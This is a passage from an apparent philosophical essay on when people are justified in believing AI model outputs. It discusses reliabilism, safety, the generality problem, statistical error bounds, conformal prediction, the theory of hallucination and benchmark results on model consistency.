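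One of Humphreys's remarks suggests a different worry, that some mistakes make us doubt a source's understanding of its subject. If a radiologist mistook a photograph of a teapot for a chest x-ray, colleagues would wonder how the radiologist had been reading x-rays. Such an error can matter even when it does no harm, because it is evidence about how someone gets their right answers.

### Decisions that need more than a justified belief

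Smart and colleagues think reliability can justify believing a model, and they compare a network with an expert bird-watcher. In their example, a novice and an expert both correctly believe that a bird is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though the expert can't explain exactly how they recognized the bird. A network trained on enough pictures of birds could be reliable in the same way, so they think demands for explanations are probably misplaced if the only aim is to justify the belief.

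Smart and colleagues don't think a model's reliability is enough to justify decisions such as whether to release a prisoner. Some American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Smart and colleagues argue that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge, and someone must be answerable for it. Prisoners can't challenge a risk score by explaining extenuating circumstances to the program, and the program can't be held answerable for the decision.

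The distinction between believing and deciding is a good one. A judge might be justified in believing that a prisoner has a 70 per cent chance of being rearrested and still have no right to refuse release without hearing the prisoner. But Smart and colleagues go too far when they claim that reliabilism leaves no room for defeat. If the prisoner shows that the program used someone else's criminal record, the judge has a defeater for the score, and Goldman's version of reliabilism can accommodate that.

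Their own remedy is a "moral wrapper" of human procedures around the model, which suggests that even an opaque model could have a place in a fair process. The process would still need some transparency, since prisoners can't correct a mistake in their records unless they know which records the program used. The claim that nobody can argue with a model also needs updating, because people can now give a language model new information in conversation and it may change its answer. That makes the answer easier to challenge but doesn't make anyone accountable for it.

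### Instruments, testifiers and experts

The grounds users need for trusting a model depend on whether it is more like an instrument or a witness. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that deep learning models don't fit the familiar categories. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on them but thinks this requires a new kind of justification. He argues that a good test record isn't enough, partly because models that do equally well in testing can behave very differently in use.

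Some instruments depend on a physical process. In a Geiger counter, for example, radiation always produces a charge under the right conditions. Users don't have to understand the process. Galileo didn't know how lenses magnify, but he could improve his telescopes by carefully testing whether they worked. Duede says a network has no such process linking the world to its output, which is just a mathematical function of its input.

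Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure based on a theory. Scientists who rely on a simulation need to know the theory's principles and when they apply. They know the arithmetic a network performs, but not what principles, if any, that arithmetic implements.

Experts are different because they have reasons that others can examine. A physicist may reasonably accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because there is a proof that somebody can check. Duede is willing to suppose that networks have reasons too, but he argues that nobody could examine them well enough to judge whether they were good. He wrote this in 2022, when researchers could recover much less of what happens inside a network than they can now.

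The contrast with physical instruments is less sharp than Duede makes it. A patient's body causes the pattern on a scan, and the pattern determines the network's output, so the tumour is physically connected to the output. The bigger difference is in how users can find the limits of each one's reliability. A thermometer responds mainly to temperature, so testing it at a few temperatures reveals a lot about where it is reliable. Scans can differ in countless ways, and nobody knows in advance which differences will affect the network's output.

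Duede's account of experts also leaves out the people whose skills most resemble a network's. Chick sexers have no proof to show anyone, and hatcheries relied on their checked results instead. The comparison that fits Baker best is between a scan classifier and a chick sexer. If the two are alike, the classifier's users can also rely on checked results without having its reasons.

Clark's belief looks more like the railway passenger's trust in a member of staff. If models were testifiers, Clark might be entitled to believe them unless there was a reason for doubt. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that models aren't the kind of thing people can trust in this way. A trustworthy informant must at least tell people what they themselves believe, and Pritchard holds that generative AI can't believe its outputs because it doesn't understand them.

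Pritchard supports the condition with Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution very well because it is her job. Her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe it, but he agrees that they can and should rely on what she teaches. So even if models have no beliefs, people may still be able to learn from their outputs, though they would need some basis for relying on them other than the model's sincerity.

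*Computational Beliefs* (Grindrod 2019) studies the beliefs people form from the outputs of learning algorithms in everyday life. For example, a driver may learn from Google Maps that there is a traffic jam, or a traveller may learn from Google Translate that a conductor has called him an idiot. Grindrod holds that such beliefs can be justified and can amount to knowledge if nothing counts against them. This isn't true in every case, since a dating site's claim that two people are well matched doesn't justify them in believing it.

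One of his arguments is that the driver would be right to take another road, and that a belief that properly guides action is probably justified. This is weak evidence, because a 40 per cent chance of a jam could make it sensible to take a slightly longer road but would not justify believing that there is a jam.

Grindrod classes these beliefs with what Ernest Sosa calls instrumental beliefs, and he thinks they depend on more basic sources of knowledge such as perception and reasoning. If he is right, Clark's step from the word on the screen to the tumour needs support from one of these sources. Grindrod still thinks these beliefs deserve separate study because they create gaps in responsibility. People treat an app as an expert, but nobody can follow how it reached its answer.

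### Pritchard's argument about generative AI

Pritchard has a further argument that doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. It uses the idea of a safe belief, which is one that could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. (This use of "safe" has nothing to do with AI safety.) Pritchard argues as follows:

1. It is appropriate to trust a source only if it could not easily be wrong.
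2. A high rate of success doesn't guarantee this. A parachute might open 99 per cent of the time but be so badly designed that it nearly fails on every jump.
3. Knowledge also requires safety.
4. Generative AI is usually right, but it could easily be wrong because it is indifferent to the truth.
5. So someone who believes an output only because generative AI produced it doesn't know that it is true.

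The parachute is a poor example for separating safety from probability. Anyone would refuse a parachute that kills one jumper in a hundred, however firmly it opened on the other 99 jumps. But it would be reasonable to choose a parachute that opens at the last moment and fails once in a billion jumps over one that opens smoothly but fails once in a thousand. Pritchard adds that skydivers carry a reserve so that they could not easily be left without an open parachute, but a reserve also makes that outcome less probable. If each parachute fails independently once in 100 jumps, both will fail only once in 10,000.

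Near failures matter when people aren't sure conditions will stay the same. A parachute that barely opens in dry weather may not open at all in rain, so its 99 per cent record is a poor guide to the next jump. This partly supports the first two steps, but only because a near failure is evidence about what would happen in slightly different conditions.

Pritchard's example for the third step is stronger. A lottery ticket holder can't know that the ticket has lost just by thinking about the odds, but can find out by reading the result in a good newspaper, even though the newspaper may be more likely to misprint the result than the ticket is to win. Safety explains the difference, because a few balls falling differently would have made the ticket a winner, while a newspaper that checks its results would not easily have printed the wrong numbers. But the example concerns knowledge, and someone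 who has only thought about the odds may still be justified in being almost certain that the ticket has lost.

For the fourth step, Pritchard relies mainly on hallucinations, the false statements and invented sources that language models sometimes produce. He notes that a model usually withdraws a false statement as soon as a user challenges it. A confused person or a liar would be more likely to defend it, so he concludes that accuracy was never essential to what counts as a good answer for the model. He also mentions image-recognition systems that describe one picture correctly but fail on another that people cannot tell apart from the first.

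A source can be indifferent to the truth and still be safe. A good thermometer, for example, could not easily be wrong about the temperature. Pritchard himself says that generative AI is more like a thermometer than a liar. Its safety depends on how closely its outputs follow the facts, which may vary a great deal from one subject to another. Similarly, the error with the pictures that look identical might not happen easily if nobody is tampering with the pictures, since someone may have to search for the exact change that fools the system.

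The most doubtful step in the argument is from errors on some questions to the claim that any given answer could easily have been wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 990 of 1,000 questions correctly. If each answer had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, whatever the question, a belief based on any of them might be unsafe. But if all ten errors are invented citations to obscure court cases, and the chatbot names the capital of France correctly however anyone asks, then its answer about France could not easily have been wrong. Researchers can look for this difference by asking the same question in several ways.

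Pritchard could reply that the user's method is to believe whatever the chatbot outputs, and that this method easily leads to false beliefs. This is the generality problem again. The reply is more convincing for users who can't tell a question about France from the kind that leads the chatbot to invent citations. They are like the person looking at a real barn among the façades. A user who trusts the chatbot about capitals and checks every citation has a better method. So Pritchard's argument works against trusting generative AI about everything, but it doesn't show that trusting it on a particular subject can never give knowledge.

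Pritchard's conclusion doesn't rule out using these systems. A user who is alert to hallucinations and checks an output can come to know that it is true, because the belief no longer rests on the output alone. Checking helps most when answers are hard to find but easy to verify, as with the factors of 391. A doctor who can't read the scan and has no biopsy or second test can't check the output this way. Pritchard also leaves open whether future kinds of AI could be trustworthy, though he doubts that AI agents will differ enough. Many models already work as agents, and users of a model that queries a reliable database before answering have a different basis for belief from users of one that doesn't.

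### Vandenburgh's robustness condition

Vandenburgh also argues that reliability is not enough without safety, but allows that some models may be safe. On this account, a model is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. That requires the model to respond to the right features and to remain correct in situations that could easily have arisen. The network that diagnosed Covid-19 partly from the space above patients' shoulders does not meet this standard, because even when it is right about a patient, it might have given a different diagnosis if the patient had stood differently.

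Vandenburgh compares this with a well-known legal example. A bus causes a crash, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus would be right more often than not, but the figure has no direct connection with this crash, and a court should require more evidence, such as a witness's testimony. Some models may be accurate in much the same way. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a model that always reports "no disease" is right 98 per cent of the time, even though its output doesn't depend on the patient.

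He concludes that people need knowledge before they stop investigating or act on an output. This seems right about ending an investigation but too strict about acting. Doctors often start treatment when they only suspect an infection, because waiting would be more dangerous.

It is also unclear whether using the right features matters apart from robustness. Suppose a network detects tumours from a texture that no textbook mentions, and stays accurate across hospitals, scanners and patients. The radiologists who judged mammograms at a glance seem to have used something similar. If tumours, or the tissue changes that lead to them, produce the texture, the lack of a name for it seems a poor reason to call it the wrong feature. The space above the shoulders is a bad feature because it can change while the disease stays the same. Grote and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell which features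 can change independently of the disease, since that takes causal knowledge that people may not have.

Stefan Buijsman requires a robust model to be reliable only in cases similar to the one at hand. If robustness meant being right in every possible situation, no one would know anything by looking. On his account, a classifier for adult chest x-rays can give knowledge about adults even if it would fail on children, as long as its users don't give it children's x-rays.

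Vandenburgh's condition is more useful than a general verdict on generative AI because people can apply it to one model and one kind of case at a time. It also exposes a gap in Baker's evidence: Baker knows that the network got 940 of 1,000 scans right, but not which kinds of scans it got wrong. Its verdicts on Baker's patients could be very safe if all 60 errors came from an old scanner that Baker's hospital doesn't own, but any of them could easily be wrong if the errors came from scans that look just like those of Baker's patients.

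## What a record of correct outputs can prove

Dr Baker believes the network because it was right on 940 of 1,000 checked scans. From this record, Baker could conclude that the network is right about 94 per cent of the time, and that it is probably right about the patient now waiting for a diagnosis. Statistics can show precisely how well the record supports the first conclusion, but the second needs a further step that is much harder to justify.

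### How far a test score can mislead

Suppose that a model's weights no longer change, and that it gives the right output on a certain share of all the cases that might come up. This share is its true accuracy, which nobody can observe directly. Testers can draw n new cases at random, check the outputs and work out the share that were right. Each case is then like one toss of a biased coin, and the observed accuracy is the average of n tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often such an average strays far from its true value. Davenport and Romberg (2017), in lecture notes from Georgia Tech, apply it to the error rate of a single fixed classification rule. The same bound holds for accuracy:

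P(|observed accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

With 10,000 cases and ε = 0.02, the right-hand side is 2 exp(−8), or about 0.0007. So fewer than one test in 1,000 would miss the true accuracy by two percentage points or more.

The formula doesn't refer to how the model works, so it applies equally to Goldberg's sum of five scores, a network with billions of weights, and a pigeon that has stopped learning. This is the best mathematical reason to think that people can establish a model's accuracy without understanding the model.

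For Baker's 1,000 scans, the bound puts the true accuracy within about 4.3 percentage points of 94 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) recommends calculating the interval exactly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. This narrows the range to about 92 to 95 per cent.

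The figure of 0.0007 is the chance that one model's score on one test is off by that much. If a company tests 100 models on the same 10,000 cases and advertises only the best score, the bound on the probability that at least one of the 100 scores is off by that much rises to about 7 per cent.

### Unseen cases from an unchanged source

The comparison with coin tosses fails if the model has already trained on the test cases. A network that memorised 1,000 scans would get all of them right but might do no better than chance on new ones, much like the pigeons that learned their training images of breast masses. Langford requires the learner to commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples.

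Developers can break this condition without training on a single test case. If they try fifty versions of a network and keep whichever does best on the test set, they have used the test set to choose the network. Researchers also often reuse the same test cases for years. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify new machine learning methods mainly by beating the best score on a relevant benchmark, a standard public test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes critics' worry that researchers gradually overfit to such tests, building models that exploit quirks in the data. A hospital would therefore learn more from a model's score on 1,000 of its own scans that no developer has seen than from the same score on a famous collection.

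The cases must also be independent of one another, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in this theory. If Baker's 1,000 scans came from 100 patients with ten scans each, and the network tended to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test would provide little more evidence than a test on 100 scans. The margin of error from Hoeffding's bound would then grow from about 4 points to almost 14.

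Finally, "true accuracy" means accuracy over the distribution that the test cases came from. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the network's accuracy on the new images may differ from its accuracy on the old ones, and the bound doesn't limit that difference, even if the hospital tests the network on more of the old images. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, shopping habits changed so quickly that some fraud-detection systems went wrong. They had learned to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, and now many honest customers were buying it.

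### Tests without a single failure

A model that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some later. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). That bound falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So after n cases without a mistake, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n.

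A network that gave a thousand correct verdicts in a row could therefore still have an error rate as high as 0.3 per cent. If a hospital group used it on 100,000 patients a year, that rate would mean 300 wrong verdicts a year. To show with the same confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million uses without one.

This makes Humphreys's worry about rare but grave errors more pressing. A face-recognition program might complete 10,000 trials without placing an innocent person at a murder scene, and that record would still be compatible with an error rate of three in 10,000. Testers can look for such errors more efficiently by choosing cases that seem likely to cause them, but those cases aren't a random sample, so a clean result doesn't yield an error rate for ordinary use.

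### One model in two clinics

Even a perfect estimate of a model's accuracy leaves a problem about individual cases. Suppose a model is right on 98 per cent of easy scans and 68 per cent of hard ones. Hard scans make up 10 per cent of the total at a general clinic and 40 per cent at a specialist clinic, where other doctors send patients they are unsure about.

| | Easy scans | Hard scans | Overall accuracy |
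|---|---|---|---|
| General clinic | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95% |
| Specialist clinic | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 68% = 86% |

Both clinics use the same model. When a doctor at the general clinic believes the model's output on a hard scan, she is using a process that is 95 per cent reliable if we describe it as "believing this model's output at this clinic", but 68 per cent reliable if we describe it as "believing this model's output on hard scans". Reliabilists have to say which description determines how reliable the process is. This is known as the generality problem.

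Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made the problem a standard objection to reliabilism in 1998. They argued that the theory doesn't settle whether any particular belief is justified without a principled way to choose the description of the process that produced it. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, illustrates the problem with the belief that one is looking at a computer. The belief is moderately justified if the relevant process is vision, and highly justified if it is vision in good conditions. If the process is vision in good conditions at this exact place and time, it may have produced only one belief, in which case it is perfectly reliable if that belief is true.

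Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant process is forming this belief from the evidence the believer actually used. Dr Clark's only evidence is that the screen reads "tumour", so every such verdict belongs to the same process, whether the scan was hard or easy. A colleague who saw that the scan was hard and took this into account would be using a different process. This seems sensible, but it means Clark can be better justified than the colleague simply because he has noticed less.

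Jack Lyons classifies processes by the steps in the believer's mind and reaches a similar result. Two beliefs come from the same process if the person followed the same mental procedure and the same factors influenced it. The difficulty of a scan counts only if it affects the doctor's thinking, for example by making the doctor hesitate over blurred images, and it doesn't affect Clark's.

James Beebe's 2004 answer allows factors outside the believer's mind to count. He starts with all the cases in which the same kind of mind uses the same procedure on the same kind of problem. He then divides them by every factor that changes the chance of being right, and takes the broadest class that no such factor divides further. This separates hard scans from easy ones, as it should. But Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that the division continues until each class contains only correct verdicts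 or only mistakes, so that every true belief counts as perfectly reliable. Among the hard scans, for example, the model may do worse on those from one scanner, and among those, worse on images of small tumours.

Lyons illustrates the problem with such narrow classes. Someone who multiplies whole numbers by adding them will get 2 × 2 right. If the relevant process is "adding to multiply 2 by 2", it never fails, yet nobody would call the person's belief that 2 × 2 = 4 justified.

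### Reliability on similar inputs

Buijsman offers another answer, which is to keep the description of the process broad but measure its reliability only over similar cases. He points out that almost every image classifier is unreliable if we count all possible inputs. In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues found that a classifier that easily recognised vehicles in their usual positions got 97 per cent of possible positions wrong and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Buijsman thinks people can still get justified beliefs from such a classifier when it is used on images of ordinary traffic.

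Buijsman proposes two restrictions on the cases used to judge a system's reliability. The first is to beliefs with similar content. If the system reports a hammer, its reliability depends on how well it recognises hammers, including those it misses, rather than printers. The second is to inputs that resemble the actual one and could plausibly occur. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for telling men from women in photographs were about 99 per cent accurate for light-skinned men, but the worst of them was about 65 per cent accurate for dark-skinned women. On Buijsman's account, a user could therefore be justified in believing such a program about a light-skinned man but not about a dark-skinned woman, even if its average accuracy were high.

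He adds that the reliability must not be an accident, and that training on similar cases is one way to ensure this. The range must also be wide enough to exclude the person who adds 2 and 2. He doesn't say exactly how wide, and he leaves open how to measure similarity. One method adds up the differences between two inputs, feature by feature. But two scans can be nearly identical point by point and still differ in the one small patch that matters. Choosing a good measure requires knowing which differences affect the disease or the network's output, and people often don't know this about an opaque model.

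Still, this seems to me the most useful of these answers, because it bases Baker's judgement on how the network did on scans like this patient's. There will be fewer of those, so the estimate of the error rate will be rougher for them than for scans in general. If only 40 of the 1,000 checked scans closely resemble this one and the network got all 40 right, then by the zero-failure rule its error rate on such scans could still be as high as about 7.5 per cent.

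### Two models that disagree

A closely related difficulty in statistics is the reference class problem. We can estimate the chance that Alice will die within a year only from people like her, but she resembles different people in different ways. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss Alfred, who attended a rodeo where about 99 per cent of the crowd hadn't paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there had paid, and so had two of the three Canadians. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The chance that he didn't pay is about 99 per cent, 10 per cent or 33 per cent, depending on which group we use.

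One might expect this to get worse when a model makes predictions about thousands of people, since two models could fit all the evidence and still disagree about a large share of them. Roth and Tolbert argue that it gets better, because the disagreement can be used as a test. Say that two models predict patients' chances of returning to hospital. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than some small amount, ε.
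2. Divide them into those for whom the first model predicts the higher chance and those for whom the second does, and take the larger group.
3. Count how many patients in that group actually returned. The models' average predictions for the group differ by more than ε, so at least one average is wrong by more than ε/2.
4. Correct the model that is wrong, and start again.

Two models might give a group of 500 patients average chances of returning of 40 and 20 per cent. If 110 of them return, the true share is 22 per cent, and lowering the first model's predictions for this group by 18 points reduces its average squared error there by 0.18², or about 0.03. Every correction reduces the error by at least some minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so repeating such corrections must eventually end. The models then nearly agree about almost everyone. In Roth and Tolbert's example,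 getting two fairly good models to agree within 5 points on 95 per cent of people takes about 34,000 data points, leaving aside constant factors, however complicated the models are.

A hospital with two conflicting models therefore doesn't have to choose between them arbitrarily. But Roth and Tolbert accept that the procedure can't determine one individual's chance. Alice may be among the 5 per cent on whom the models still differ. Even if they agree about her, both may be wrong. Both could give a 30 per cent chance of returning to patients in a group where half have no chance and half have a 60 per cent chance, if nothing in the records distinguishes the two halves.

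### Conformal prediction

Another method gives users a guarantee along with each output. It is called conformal prediction, and Vladimir Vovk and others developed it. Instead of a single answer, the user gets a list of answers that will include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. A simple version for a scan classifier works like this:

1. Take 999 checked scans that the network didn't train on. Score each one by subtracting from 1 the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so that bad errors get high scores.
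2. Put the scores in order and use the 900th lowest as a cut-off.
3. For a new scan, score each possible answer in the same way and list those at or below the cut-off.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The list includes the right answer whenever that score is among the first 900, which happens at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds even for a bad network, although its lists will be long.

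The 90 per cent is an average over scans. At the general clinic, where a tenth of the scans are hard, the lists could contain the right answer for 95 per cent of easy scans and only 45 per cent of hard ones, because 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90. The average can also hide differences between long and short lists. Suppose that for 500 of 1,000 scans the list reads "tumour or no tumour". Those lists always contain the truth but give the doctor no information. If the network gives single answers for the other 500 scans, it needs only 400 of them to be correct to reach 900 correct lists. A doctor who sees the single answer "tumour" might think it is 90 per cent reliable, when single answers are right only 80 per cent of the time.

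Testers can reduce the first problem by setting a separate cut-off for each kind of scan, if they can identify the kinds in advance and have enough checked examples of each. But without assumptions about how scans relate to diseases, no method can guarantee 90 per cent for every possible patient and still give informative lists.

### Why language models state falsehoods

There is a theory about which cases are hard for language models, meaning that they lead to hallucinations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented court cases that they believed were real. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends that paper's results and traces such errors to the first stage of training and to the way developers later grade models.

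In the first stage, a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with an apparently easier task, which is to tell whether a given statement is valid. They set a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because one can count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of possible valid statements, then

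error rate when producing text ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training distribution.

The proof has two cases, one for each way the model can fail the test. If the model gives a falsehood a probability above the cut-off, it will produce that falsehood at least twice as often as the falsehood appears in the test. If it gives true statements probabilities below the cut-off, those probabilities add up to at most V/E. A well-calibrated model must still give statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution does, so the rest has to go to falsehoods.

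When the model answers questions, V and E become the numbers of valid and wrong answers to each question. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the model fails 10 per cent of the test and δ is 0.01, it must answer wrongly at least 18 per cent of the time.

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and training on real text would probably lead to more errors. It also treats every plausible statement as either valid or wrong. The theorem is informative only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is normally small after the first stage of training, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

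"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. The error rate on these should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many of the species in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. Similarly, if 20 per cent of birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the text names them many times.

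This explanation fits references to books and articles less well. Models have often invented references, even though other documents usually mention a published work several times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network may just be a worse way to store titles than a database. So a user can't tell which questions are hard for a model just from how often the answer appears in print.

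None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also attributes hallucination to grading that encourages guessing over honesty about uncertainty. Developers adjust models after the first stage of training partly to reduce false statements, so the question is why this hasn't removed more of them.

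Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model in advance that wrong answers carry a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, so that answering raises its expected score only if the answer's chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 points for abstaining.

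Guessing certainly raises a model's expected score under the usual rule. It is less certain that this is the main reason models still guess, since that depends on how strongly test scores influence developers' decisions. The 2026 paper gives some evidence that the scores discourage improvement. When four models each answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers conflicted, all four made fewer errors but scored lower on accuracy.

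Users who rely on accuracy scores can choose the wrong model. Suppose one model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 630 right, while another answers all 1,000 and gets 650 right. The second is more accurate by the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly, at 65 per cent against 63. But 90 per cent of the answers the first model gives are right, compared with 65 per cent of the second's, and someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs those figures.

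## Tests of where models' errors fall

Dr Baker knows that the network got 60 of 1,000 scans wrong, but not what those 60 had in common. Researchers can investigate this by changing one thing about a case, such as the angle of a photograph or the wording of a question, and checking whether the model still gets it right.

These tests measure different properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. A model is reliable if its answers are mostly right. It is stable if it gives the same answer whenever the question is really the same, so a classifier that reports "no tumour" for every scan is stable. It signals its limits if it reports low confidence, or gives no answer, in the cases where it is likely to be wrong.

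### Altered pictures, odd angles and ink

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. A year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues showed how to compute such a change in one step. They took the slope of the loss for each pixel, rather than for each weight as in training, and made every pixel very slightly brighter or darker, whichever raised the loss. Each change is tiny, but a picture has tens of thousands of pixels, and the effects on the output add up. After such a change, one classifier went from 58 per cent confidence that a picture showed a panda to 99 per cent confidence that it showed a gibbon.

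Pritchard's argument from fragility relies partly on pictures like these, which somebody usually has to search for. But the vehicle classifier that Michael Alcorn and colleagues tested failed on objects that any driver might come across after an accident, such as an overturned school bus.

Medical classifiers have made errors because of details that doctors ignore. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they photograph or remove it. In 2019, Julia Winkler and colleagues gave a melanoma classifier images of the same moles with and without ink. It correctly cleared 84 per cent of the harmless moles without ink, but only 46 per cent with it. Since the moles were the same, the ink must have caused the drop. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Medical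 classifiers have also relied on the empty space above patients' shoulders.

These classifiers were reliable on ordinary test images but not on cases just outside that range. The panda classifier's confidence didn't indicate this limit, since it rose when the classifier was wrong.

Current models take text and images together and answer questions on almost any subject, so researchers now also vary whole questions and scenes.

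### Easy questions asked many times

For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. They began with social media posts showing elementary mistakes by leading models. They assembled 500 trial questions from these and similar material, and sorted the skills involved into 23 kinds, such as simple arithmetic or counting objects. They then wrote new questions so that no model could have been trained on them.

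Each new question had to depend on a single skill and be so easy that a leading model's failure would seem absurd. At least one of five models available in spring 2026 also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The group found 321 questions that met these conditions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

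The finished exam has 136 families of four questions. Each family contains an original question and three variations on its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Google keeps most of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

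Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on questions grouped in families of four. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single attempt, and could solve every family given several attempts. But when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on repeated attempts, they passed only 85.8 per cent of families on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4 per cent. One weaker model could also solve nearly every family given several attempts but passed just 18.6 per cent, so its problem was consistency more than ability.

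These figures also show that the best models' errors are concentrated in certain families of questions. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and made its mistakes at random, it would pass 0.97⁸ of the families, or 78 per cent, with two attempts at each of the four questions, and 0.97¹⁶, or 61 per cent, with four attempts at each. The best models did much better than that. This concentration helps users who can recognise those questions, and it weakens Pritchard's step from some errors to doubt about every answer.

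The same point applies to longer tasks. Rojas warns that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will complete 23 steps without a mistake only about half the time. But if its errors are concentrated in certain kinds of step, it may fail almost every time on a 23-step task that includes one of them and succeed almost every time on a task that doesn't.

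Many of the hard steps involve looking at pictures. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, though only 58 per cent of the questions include a picture. Models therefore got questions with pictures wrong about twice as often as questions without. Rojas lists the main visual mistakes as misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent).

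Kelly and colleagues found that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that reasoning in text can correct a bad inference but can't easily recover a detail the model missed in the picture, such as a sixth mug when it registered only five.

The exam measures reliability and stability together, because a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would fail the family. It doesn't measure whether models know their limits. It also can't provide an error rate for easy questions in general, because it includes only questions that some model had already got wrong. Current models probably score above 97 per cent on the easy questions people normally ask.

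### Hard pictures and different set-ups

Consistency also matters on difficult questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, gave each model in *VIALS-AA* (2026) 161 tasks about scientific images, three times each. The leader in early November, Gemini 4 Carbon, solved 103 tasks (64 per cent) all three times, and GPT-6 Astra solved 101. Some models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once but differed much more in how many they solved all three times.

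Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools to inspect the images 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol, but scored 60 per cent to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59. As with the easy questions, extra work after the first look seems to have achieved little, though the models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter.

A model's success can also depend on the software around it, which testers call a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September 2026 that the model scored 62.7 per cent on a set of interactive puzzles with the organisation's standard harness, which lets a model keep notes. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that it scored 99.9 per cent with a different set-up.

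This is the generality problem again. "GPT-6 Astra solving these puzzles" describes at least two processes, one much more reliable than the other, so neither figure is the model's "real" reliability. Someone deciding whether to believe the model's outputs needs results for the set-up they will use. A hospital that tests a model with one program and then installs it with another has tested the wrong process.

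### Wrong answers and declined questions

The exam's questions had answers that anyone could work out. Questions of fact are different because a model may not have the information, and then the best response is to say so. Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience that measures how often models do this, separately from their accuracy. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly when it could have declined, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

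Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59 per cent of the cases where it lacked a correct answer, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 55 per cent. Astra still ranked second in factual accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

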